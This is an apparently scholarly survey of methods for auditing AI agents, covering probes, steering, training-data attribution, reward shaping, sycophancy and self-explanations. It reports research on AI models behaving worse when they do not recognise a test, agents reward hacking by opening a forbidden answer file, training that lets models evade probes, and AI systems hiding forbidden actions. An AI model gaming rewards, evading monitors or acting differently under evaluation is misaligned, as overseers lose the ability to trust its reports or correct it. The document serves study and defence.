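A probe can only find features that somebody thought to label. If an auditor probes the email agent for "confidential" and gets a low reading, the network may not have encoded confidentiality, or it may have encoded it in a way that a linear probe can't pick up. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They consider behavioural tests unreliable for a model that hides its aims, but they aren't sure that current methods for studying networks are good enough for such a model either.

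Researchers have tried to find features without choosing them beforehand. Examining a network's neurons, its smallest units, one at a time may not reveal them, because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often train a second network to separate the concepts. Rudin's objection applies here too, since the second network only approximates the first.

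In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread this evidence and that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data, Cammarata finds that at least 99% of them are. If that also holds for large language models, researchers could study networks directly.

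Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and others doubt it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Being able to read individual neurons wouldn't be enough to understand an action, because the action depends on how a great many of them combine. Similarly, people can read every node in VIPER's 9,757-node tree for the running robot but still can't take in the whole tree.

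An auditor with a specific question doesn't need to understand the whole network. Buurmeijer and colleagues needed one feature per task. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that even partial findings can rule out explanations. But an incomplete search can't establish that a network contains nothing harmful.

Even when the search finds something, its label can mislead. Häon and colleagues warn that their "slow" vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector for "up" in one model or task may have a different effect in another. The failure directions in *RoboIRS* carry a similar risk.

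The usual remedy is to intervene on a direction, as Bush and colleagues did, and compare the effect with that of random vectors. This can show that the direction affects behaviour, but it can't fully establish what the direction means, because several descriptions may fit the same effect and a strong shift may put the network into states it never reaches by itself.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

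Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability research to be judged by its practical use, report that prompting or fine-tuning often worked better than interpretability methods on AxBench, a standard set of tests for steering language models. If a developer can get the same change by prompting, there is little reason to search for a steering vector.

In the robot experiments, changing the instruction was always weaker than steering with a probe, although it beat value vectors in two of the four tasks in Buurmeijer and colleagues' table. Robot models may just be worse than language models at following detailed instructions, in which case steering's advantage could shrink as they improve. Other simple methods did better than changing the instruction. Lei and colleagues also had the robot generate 16 possible movements at each step and carry out the one that a classifier rated most likely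 to succeed. This averaged 58.6%, compared with 66.2% for steering, and beat steering on seven of the 15 tasks. But it took about eight times as long to compute, which matters for a robot that has to keep moving.

Steering also requires access to the network's internals. A company that rents a model can change the prompt, but usually can't add a vector to a representation. Orgad and colleagues see the most promise in small repairs, which could avoid the cost and off-target effects of retraining, but they concede that such repairs aren't yet fully practical.

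### From full explanations to monitoring

Two of the leading research teams no longer have a complete explanation of neural networks as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress.

Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the model might behave differently when it recognised a test, Anthropic's researchers steered it against representations associated with being evaluated. Nanda and colleagues report that the rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests then rose from 0% to about 8%. Unless the steering itself caused the misaligned behaviour, the ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was. An auditor with access only to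 the model's outputs couldn't have run this check.

Anthropic's own team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the team had mainly aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they work together, but that this has proved difficult. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what led to the model's decisions, which its outputs may not reveal.

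Turning representations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a representation in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the representation from the description alone. Both are rewarded when the rebuilt version is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original. An auditor can read the description without choosing a feature first.

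Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model's representations indicated that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention a test. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could contain a false statement and still help the second copy rebuild the representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and also tried this one on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

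Anthropic now bases some of the monitors for its working systems on tools that translate representations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

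## The case for changing what the agent learns from

Steering a finished model or filtering its outputs does not change how it was trained. If the email agent discloses customer details because raters preferred detailed emails, a filter on outgoing mail may catch the emails, but training has still pushed the model towards including such details, and it may include them in its reports too. The underlying difficulty, as Barez and colleagues write, is that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

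Biderman and colleagues call the usual approach "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for correcting mistakes in editing instead of on set. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 returned mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's associations stayed the same. Google Photos labelled Black users as apes, and after years of failed repairs Google stopped the app from recognising primates.

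Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- **Predicting** a property of a model before its training ends. Developers can already forecast a language model's average error at predicting text from its size and the amount of computation.
- **Intervening** when a training run is going wrong. If a model starts to memorise private records, for example, a developer could take them out of the remaining data.
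- **Designing** a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they really work in it. Using the real proportions in the training data isn't enough, and nobody yet has a training method that produces the right result.

### What a developer can change

The table applies the main options to the email agent.

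| What changes | Example | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Remove practice emails that contain customer details | The training data, and a way to find the relevant examples |
| Reward | Deduct points for disclosing details | A score for the unwanted behaviour |
| Prompts during training | Ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, then drop the request | A prompt that reliably produces the behaviour |
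| Representations during training | Add a steering vector while the model trains | The weights, and a direction that corresponds to the behaviour |
| Order and timing | Move sensitive records to another point in the run | Control over the order of the data, and saved checkpoints |

Checkpoints are copies of the weights from different points in training, and a developer can test them to find out when a behaviour appeared. Every option also requires enough computation to retrain the agent, and a test that measures the behaviour before and after.

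Researchers predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. Models also seem unusually likely to memorise text that appears about 10% to 20% of the way through training, so moving sensitive records earlier isn't necessarily safe.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

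The most direct way to find out what a training example does is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs. Data attribution methods estimate these effects instead.

One common tool is the influence function, which *TUCO* (2026) uses to choose simulated demonstrations for training real robots. It gives the effect of counting one example z slightly more during training:

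influence of z = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here f is the behaviour the developer measures, ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the example, and ∇ means the slope with respect to each weight. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. The last factor, ∇ℓ(z), describes how the example pushes the weights. H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the weights, which is smaller where the rest of the data constrains them more tightly. ∇f converts the change in the weights into a change in behaviour. To estimate the effect of removing the example, the developer reverses the sign and divides by the number of training examples.

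For example, a model might have a single weight, which is also its prediction, and be fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is the average, 3. For the example 6, the slope of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3, and both H and ∇f are 1, so the influence is 3. The estimated effect of removing the 6 is −3/3 = −1, which would bring the prediction down to 2. Refitting the model without the 6 would give 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, so the estimated change is a third too small. With 1,000 examples, it would be only 0.1% too small. The estimate is less reliable for neural networks, and their H is too large to calculate exactly, so researchers have to approximate further.

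A robot's developer usually cares whether a whole run succeeds. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore have the trained robot attempt the task, then mark each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. They calculate how much each demonstration contributed to every action in a run and multiply that by the run's mark. A demonstration that mostly supported actions in failed runs gets a low score, and the developer can remove it and retrain the robot.

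In one test, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by first picking it up and repositioning it. The data contained twice as many demonstrations of sliding as of repositioning. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot slid the bin in every run and always failed. After the researchers selected demonstrations by influence and retrained the robot on them, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. A competing method that kept the most consistent demonstrations didn't help, because sliding was the more consistent technique.

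In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, horizontal pulls mostly occurred in front of a white background, and the robot had learned to associate the colour with that movement. Selecting the training data by influence raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

These are large improvements, even with only 25 trials per result. The method needed about 25 test runs on a physical robot, a practical number. But the benefit depends on the data. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. The method also scores each demonstration separately, so it can miss cases where two demonstrations matter only together.

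*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to vision-language-action models with billions of weights. Across six tasks on a physical robot, a model trained on the two thirds of demonstrations that the method selected succeeded in 68% of runs, compared with 60% for a model trained on all of them. With 150 runs each, that gap could be due to chance. But a model trained on a random two thirds succeeded in only 50% of runs, which is good evidence that the method works better than random selection.

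### Two questions about one example

Training is partly random, so a developer who trains twice on the same data, with different starting weights and the examples in a different order, gets two different models. The question of what a training example does can therefore mean two things, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse them.

A developer choosing data for the next model wants to know how a newly trained model would behave without the example. An investigator looking into the email incident wants to know how this particular model would have turned out if the example had been missing and the rest of the run had stayed the same. Suppose a customer's record came up near the end of training. It may have affected this model strongly, but in a new run with the data reshuffled, it would probably come up earlier and matter less. The investigator should then blame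 the record, while the developer may gain little by removing it.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) address the investigator's question in *MAGIC* by treating the entire training run as one calculation that starts with a weight for each example and ends with the model's behaviour. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the slope of this calculation is called a metagradient and has one entry per example. Each entry measures how the behaviour would respond to a small change in that example's weight. The paper also reports that the resulting predictions match the effects of removing data almost perfectly.

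Calculating a metagradient requires the intermediate models of the training run, and storing every one would take too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which uses metagradients to decide which robot demonstrations to collect next, describes saving occasional checkpoints and rebuilding any model in between by repeating the updates from the checkpoint before it. A company that kept only the final weights can't do this. Metagradients also work only for smooth training procedures, in which small changes in the data have correspondingly small effects.

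### How a reward changes probabilities

Influence functions start from the examples, but a developer can also start from the reward. Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximise

expected reward − b × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's outputs y, where π₀ is the original policy and π the new one. The number b sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Written out, the objective is the sum over all outputs of

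π(y) × [r(y) − b log(π(y)/π₀(y))] = −b × π(y) × log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b)) ).

This sum is largest when π(y) is proportional to the expression it is divided by, so the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the original weight of each output by exp(r/b), and the odds between two outputs change by exp(difference in reward / b).

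Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a flattering one, and the flattering one earns 0.7 more reward. With a penalty weight of b = 0.5, the odds of flattery rise from 1 to exp(0.7/0.5) = exp(1.4), or about 4.06, so the model flatters about 80% of the time, even though nobody intended to reward flattery. With a weaker penalty, b = 0.1, it would flatter 99.9% of the time.

If the developer can measure flattery and subtracts 0.7 from the flattering answer's reward, the two rewards are equal again and the model returns to 50%. Subtracting twice as much reduces flattery to 20%, so the same method can push a behaviour below its original level. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by treating a reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness and flattery, and trying to cancel the ones that nobody meant to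 reward. This requires the concepts to be independent. If the flattery score also rises when an answer is merely polite, subtracting it will make the model less polite.

### Inspecting preferences before training on them

Developers often don't write a reward at all. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, label one as preferred, and raise its probability relative to the rejected one. This is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The pairs imply a reward, but nobody can read it off them directly. Bhalla and colleagues try to make it visible before training starts:

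1. They run a model on every prompt and on both answers, and use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates representations into features, to record which features are active.
2. They group features that tend to occur together, so that a group corresponds to a recognisable topic or behaviour.
3. For each pair of groups, they calculate a difference. They take how much more strongly an answer feature appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, average it over one kind of prompt, and subtract the average for all other prompts.
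4. They rank the results and show them in a viewer, with example prompts and a short description written by a language model.

The third step matters because a behaviour can be right for some prompts and wrong for others. If preferred answers contain more refusals overall, the model might be learning to refuse dangerous requests or to refuse harmless ones. A developer can tell the difference by looking at refusals separately for each kind of prompt. The viewer can also take an answer feature and show where in the data it is rewarded most.

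Once a person has marked a concept as unwanted, there are four ways to keep the model from learning it:

- **Filtering** removes the examples, or just the words, that carry the concept.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. In the flattery example, a prompt that by itself raises flattery from 50% to 80% already accounts for the whole effect of the reward, so the weights have nothing left to learn. The developer then removes the prompt when the model goes into use.
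- **Steering during training** works the same way, with a vector in place of the prompt. The developer adds the unwanted concept to the representations while the model trains and takes it away afterwards.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, as in the calculation above.

To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the training data for 5% of prompts so that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, would learn one of five traits: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, or mentioning goblins. This was enough to teach each trait. The model trained to mention goblins did so in half its answers to one set of test questions. All four methods reduced the traits substantially, although removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which are not tied to particular words. The researchers knew which traits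 they had planted, so the test shows only that the methods can suppress a known trait, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

The harder test was Dolci, an open dataset used to train the Olmo 3 language models. Bhalla and colleagues predicted how training on its preference pairs would change Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model and compared the results with their predictions. Predictions that started from answer features accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Predictions that started from kinds of prompts accounted for 58%, probably because many of these kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts may be less accurate.

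The viewer also revealed problems that few developers would have looked for. Some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and after training the model refused fewer harmful requests. Other pairs taught it to agree too readily with speculative physics, to name the benchmark a question came from, and to add links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

Correcting these problems was less successful than finding them. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only reward shaping fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement in these models. For four narrow behaviours, including the physics one, the best method reduced the problem on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Corrections also spread to related behaviour.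 For example, correcting the use of bold text also affected other kinds of formatting.

### When no single example is responsible

The cause of a behaviour can be hard to find in the data, as with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on preference pairs.

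The researchers searched the roughly 260,000 pairs for the cause. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model abandoning a correct answer. They then ranked the pairs with an attribution method that had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work. Deleting the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made almost no difference.

The cause was how the developers had produced the data. In about half the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so the trained model learned sycophancy along with quality. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels to make the small model's answers the preferred ones, it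 fell to 0.6%.

That experiment is strong evidence about the cause, even though no individual example in the data looked responsible. It also suggests a remedy: having models with similar levels of sycophancy write both answers. But a developer who relied on attribution to individual examples would have missed the cause, and reading the data wouldn't have helped much either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a related case, in which researchers selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000. The selected pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy, but they made five models more sycophantic.

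The conclusion of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with Blank's. The researchers tested checkpoints of three open models, including Olmo 3, on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

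The two teams measured different things. Yang and colleagues' benchmarks cover agreement with political opinions and excessive emotional support as well as giving way on facts, and their factual test uses different questions and objections from the other team's. For another model, Tülu 3, both teams found that sycophancy about facts fell slightly during preference training. So the stage at which sycophancy appears depends on which kind a developer means and how the developers made the data. If most of it was there before preference training, cleaning up the preference pairs can't remove it. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar limit with reward shaping, which brought general sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training. Stronger shaping made the model less capable without reducing sycophancy further.

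Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to prevent the rise that Blank's team had found without changing the data. They located a direction for sycophancy in the model's representations before preference training. During training, they added a penalty whenever the model's preference for one answer over the other depended on that direction. The penalty was the square of

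(slope of the preference along the direction) × (position of the representation along the direction).

This penalty allows the model to represent sycophancy but discourages using it to choose between answers. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level while the model kept nearly all the other gains from training, and the method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Filtering, inoculation prompting and ordinary reward shaping did no better than making the model learn less from the data. These results are encouraging for people who want to use interpretability during training, but the test covered only one kind of sycophancy.

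### Rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes

When an agent acts over many steps, its developer must also choose whether to reward outcomes, single steps or both. The goalkeeper earns points for saves, which are outcomes, and loses points for each jittery movement, which is a single step. A developer can reward outcomes without knowing how to do the task well, as long as success is easy to recognise. But the agent may find a way to succeed that the developer would have forbidden.

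Fel and colleagues built a task where this happens. A language-model agent reads numbers from a file and has to combine them arithmetically to reach a target. The task gives it only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the exact target, but the instructions forbid opening it. A correct answer on the nth attempt earns 0.8 + 0.2/n, so the agent gets 1 point for succeeding on the first try and 0.9 on the second. An honest agent can also earn full marks, because the target is always the lowest number in the range.

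With this reward alone, the share of runs in which the agent opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then fitted a probe to distinguish forbidden tool calls from permitted ones. They took its highest reading in each run, compared it with the readings from other runs, and subtracted the result from the reward. With this penalty, the agent almost never opened the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. Discarding the runs in which it cheated worked in only one of three attempts.

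The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the agent hadn't trained on, where another forbidden file contained the best move. Agents trained on outcomes alone opened that file in 99% of runs, compared with at most 0.4% for agents trained with the probe.

In this experiment, a single bad step lowered the reward for the whole run. A reward can also target the problem more precisely. To discourage harmful text, Fel and colleagues gave each token a penalty based on the probe's readings from that token onward, with later readings counting for less. On a standard test scored from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2% before training.

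Step-based rewards can go wrong in other ways too. If an agent earned points each time it picked up a key, it could repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, unless it also lost points for dropping it, as it does in Potteiger and colleagues' behaviour tree. Someone also has to know what a good step looks like and be able to write that down as a reward, which not everyone can do. When an agent's log shows a forbidden step, such as opening a file, a developer can deduct points for it without a probe. A probe is more useful for steps that look harmless in the log.

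### Cost and incomplete theory

Changing what an agent learns from takes more computation than patching it. A company can add a filter without retraining anything, whereas Agia and colleagues report that scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the robot's policy. The amount of computation needed is falling. For 50 simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues cut the calculation from 8,054.6 hours on a single graphics processor (about 11 months) to 25.7 hours. Agia and colleagues also found that demonstrations chosen with a small policy improved a much larger model, so a developer may not need to analyse the large one.

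Missing records are harder to make up for. Yang and colleagues could do their study only because the developers had published checkpoints from each stage of training and most of the data. Even then, the text that Tülu 3's underlying model first learned from was unavailable.

Biderman and colleagues answer the argument from cost by pointing to how often patches fail. Further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and users have got around that training by phrasing requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data. These failures show that patches are unreliable, but not that changes to training are more reliable. The mixed results on Dolci suggest that developers should test both.

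Other critics doubt that a useful theory of training is possible, because networks are too complex and training is partly random. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that researchers can already forecast a model's average error. They concede that a forecast can succeed without explaining anything. A reliable forecast may still be enough for a developer who wants to correct one behaviour.

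Safety researchers also object that people are using these models now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept this and want to keep short-term patches while the research continues. They are less sympathetic to leaving the research to AI systems, whose findings might lead to better models without anyone understanding why.

### Training against one's own measuring tools

If a developer trains a model to lower a probe's reading, the training can succeed in two ways. The model may stop the unwanted behaviour, or its representations may change so that the probe no longer detects it. An auditor who relied on the same probe would see a low reading either way.

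Fel and colleagues checked for this in the forbidden-file experiment. Before training, the probe classified tool calls with 98% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When training adjusted the weights directly to lower the probe's reading, the agent stopped cheating, but the probe's accuracy also fell to 57%. When the reading only counted towards the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A direct adjustment can change how a given run is represented, while a reward mainly changes which runs the agent produces.

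In both cases, the trained model still contained the information, and a new probe fitted to it reached 97% or 98%. In the experiments on harmful text, one original probe tended to rate safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones after long training, but a new probe worked almost as well as the original had at the start.

This is a good reply to the fear that such training must make a model unreadable, but it has limits. An auditor still needs labelled examples to fit the new probe, and may need a different kind of probe. Fel and colleagues used an existing technique to erase information about the background from one layer of an image classifier. Linear probes on that layer then performed little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe could still identify the background almost perfectly.

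A developer can reduce the risk by using a frozen copy of the original model to calculate the score, since training can't alter the copy's representations. The trained model's output can still shift towards whatever text the copy scores well. After long training with a frozen copy, the models in the harmfulness experiment produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores but were of little use.

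## Whether a description of an agent predicts its next actions

Auditors usually want a description of an agent so they can predict what it will do next. A company that has worked out how its office assistant came to email a customer's confidential details must still decide whether to let the assistant write tomorrow's emails. A log, a set of extracted rules or a probe reading can be accurate about the past without helping the company make that decision.

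The four views give different reasons to expect a description to hold in new situations. If a behaviour tree controls the agent, the description is the program, so it holds wherever the program runs. People who rely on records and tests expect new situations to resemble the ones they have seen. Interpretability researchers expect a representation that produced an action before to produce it again. Researchers who study training expect behaviour that was rewarded in the training data to carry over to situations the data didn't cover. The first expectation needs no checking, and experiments can check the other three.

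### Predicting with and without a description

A fair test needs a baseline, because many predictions are easy without any description. If an agent approves 95% of loans, anyone can predict its decisions with 95% accuracy by always answering "approve".

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built such a test for the explanations that language models give of their own answers. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new one. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's score is

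(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A negative score means the explanation misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The models' explanations of their own answers removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. So the models' own explanations contained information about their decisions that other models couldn't supply.

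Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

These questions had yes-or-no answers and a short list of facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried a similar test on mistakes and unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations, which are closer to what an auditor investigates. Two Qwen models' explanations of themselves did not help the predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse.

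### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Saliency maps had already given researchers reason to be wary of descriptions that look convincing. These are the highlighted screens that couldn't show the purpose of the *Overcooked* agent's move to the right. One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the agent's output changes, and repeat this for every patch.

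In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can hit the top layers from behind. A saliency map of a trained agent highlighted the area around such a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, mirrored the bricks, first alone and then with the ball and paddle. The highlighting didn't follow the tunnel in either case.

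Their change was a better test than blurring because a mirrored wall is a position the game could really reach. A blurred screen never occurs in play, so the network's response to one may reveal little about how it plays. But they checked only the map, not the agent's aim, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels for reasons the map didn't capture.

Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

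### Similar rules, different actions

A list of rules makes more definite predictions than a bright patch on a screen. Liu trained eight policies on each of two small standard tasks, using the same method but different random starting points, and extracted rules from the agents' logs. In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm upwards.

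To make the rules comparable, Liu described situations in the same vocabulary for all eight policies. Liu sorted each measurement, such as the angle of the pole, into one of four ranges, and each combination of ranges was a symbol. CartPole's four measurements gave 4⁴ = 256 possible symbols, and Acrobot's six gave 4,096. A program then went through each policy's training log and recorded a rule if the policy had responded to a symbol with the same action at least eight times and at least 70% of the time. One rule might be "if the pole leans right and is falling to the right, push right".

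Liu compared the resulting sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules across both. If one agent has rules A, B and C, and another has B, C and D, they share two of four rules, so the index is 0.5. The average over all pairs of policies was 0.56 in CartPole and 0.096 in Acrobot. For two sets of 100 rules each, an index of 0.56 would mean sharing about 72 rules.

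Liu then compared two CartPole policies with an index of 0.58. Their rules had 77 symbols in common and recommended the same action for every one. But the policies chose the same action in only 51.4% of 10,000 new situations, half of them from new runs of each policy. Guessing each policy's more common action in its own runs would have been right 51.3% of the time.

The two policies had come to use different parts of the task. In situations from the second policy's runs, the first policy pushed in one direction 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the second divided its pushes almost evenly. In situations from the first policy's runs, the second policy pushed in the opposite direction all 5,000 times. Each symbol also covered many situations, so two policies could agree on a symbol as a whole but disagree about most of the situations within it. The rules came from training, when the policies were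 still changing and chose their actions partly at random, whereas Liu compared the finished policies.

This is good evidence that an auditor can't infer similar behaviour from similar rules, but weaker evidence about whether rules predict the behaviour of the agent they came from. Liu measured agreement for only one pair of policies. One kept the pole up for all 500 steps and the other for about 131, so it isn't surprising that they acted differently.

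Liu also measured prediction more directly. In new CartPole runs, a policy's own rules covered 48% of the steps on average and made no prediction for the others. Where the rules applied, they matched the policy's action 89% of the time.

The table shows how the two tasks came out on Liu's six tests of auditability.

| Test | What it checks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace integrity | Whether replaying the log reproduces every recorded step | Passed on both tasks |
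| Lossless coding | Whether a program can rebuild the log exactly from a compressed version | Passed on both, though the files were 8% to 10% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | How much of the behaviour the rules apply to | 48% of steps for one CartPole policy's rules |
| Behavioural agreement | Whether two policies act alike in fresh situations | 51.4% for one CartPole pair, about the same as guessing |
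| Composition quality | Whether a policy built from all eight sets of rules performs well | 206 out of 500 in CartPole, where four of the original policies scored 500; −443 in Acrobot, where the worst score is −500 |
| Value-model reliability | Whether a fitted model can estimate how good each action is | Failed on both tasks |

Averaging the six would hide that the logs were perfect and the agreement was no better than chance. The low Acrobot score came largely from the mismatch between training and use. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the policies' highest-rated actions, the combined policy's score rose to −142.

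The study has one author, Liu, and covers two toy tasks. Liu tried only one way of dividing situations into symbols, and says a different way could change the results.

### Models with a known rule

A description of an ordinary agent is hard to grade because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pando* by training 720 small language models to follow randomly generated decision trees. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts, and its tree used between one and four of those facts.

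A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly. Another third learned to give confident explanations based on facts that played no part in their decisions, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. A language model acting as an auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and sometimes one extra source of information. It wrote down the rule the model seemed to be following, and another language model used that rule to predict 90 further decisions. The table shows the average accuracy of these predictions.

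| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Slopes of the model's answer | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The slopes measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a fact changed slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, traces the answer back through the network and divides credit for it among the facts.

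Correct explanations were the most useful information, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether its explanations are correct. Relevance patching was a little less accurate than a correct explanation and worked about equally well in all three groups. The other internal tools, including the sparse autoencoder, did no better than the ten decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these tools mostly reflected which fact the model was reading and hardly reflected whether that fact affected the decision.

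Ten past decisions were enough for the auditor to reach 75% accuracy by looking for a rule behind them. A simple program that copied the decision from the most similar past case reached only about 65%. Another program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes. It reached 76% to 79% without looking inside the model, nearly as good as relevance patching. But it was designed knowing that the rule was a decision tree, and an auditor of the office assistant would not have that information.

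All the methods got much worse as the rules grew more complicated. For models with no explanation training, the auditor predicted with 94% accuracy from ten decisions alone when the tree used one fact. When the tree used four, every method in the table scored between 57% and 61%, where chance is 50%. Relevance patching still raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 34 to 57 out of 100, but it raised prediction accuracy by less than four percentage points. A tree with four facts contains 15 tests, and knowing which facts matter doesn't determine the cut-off in each one.

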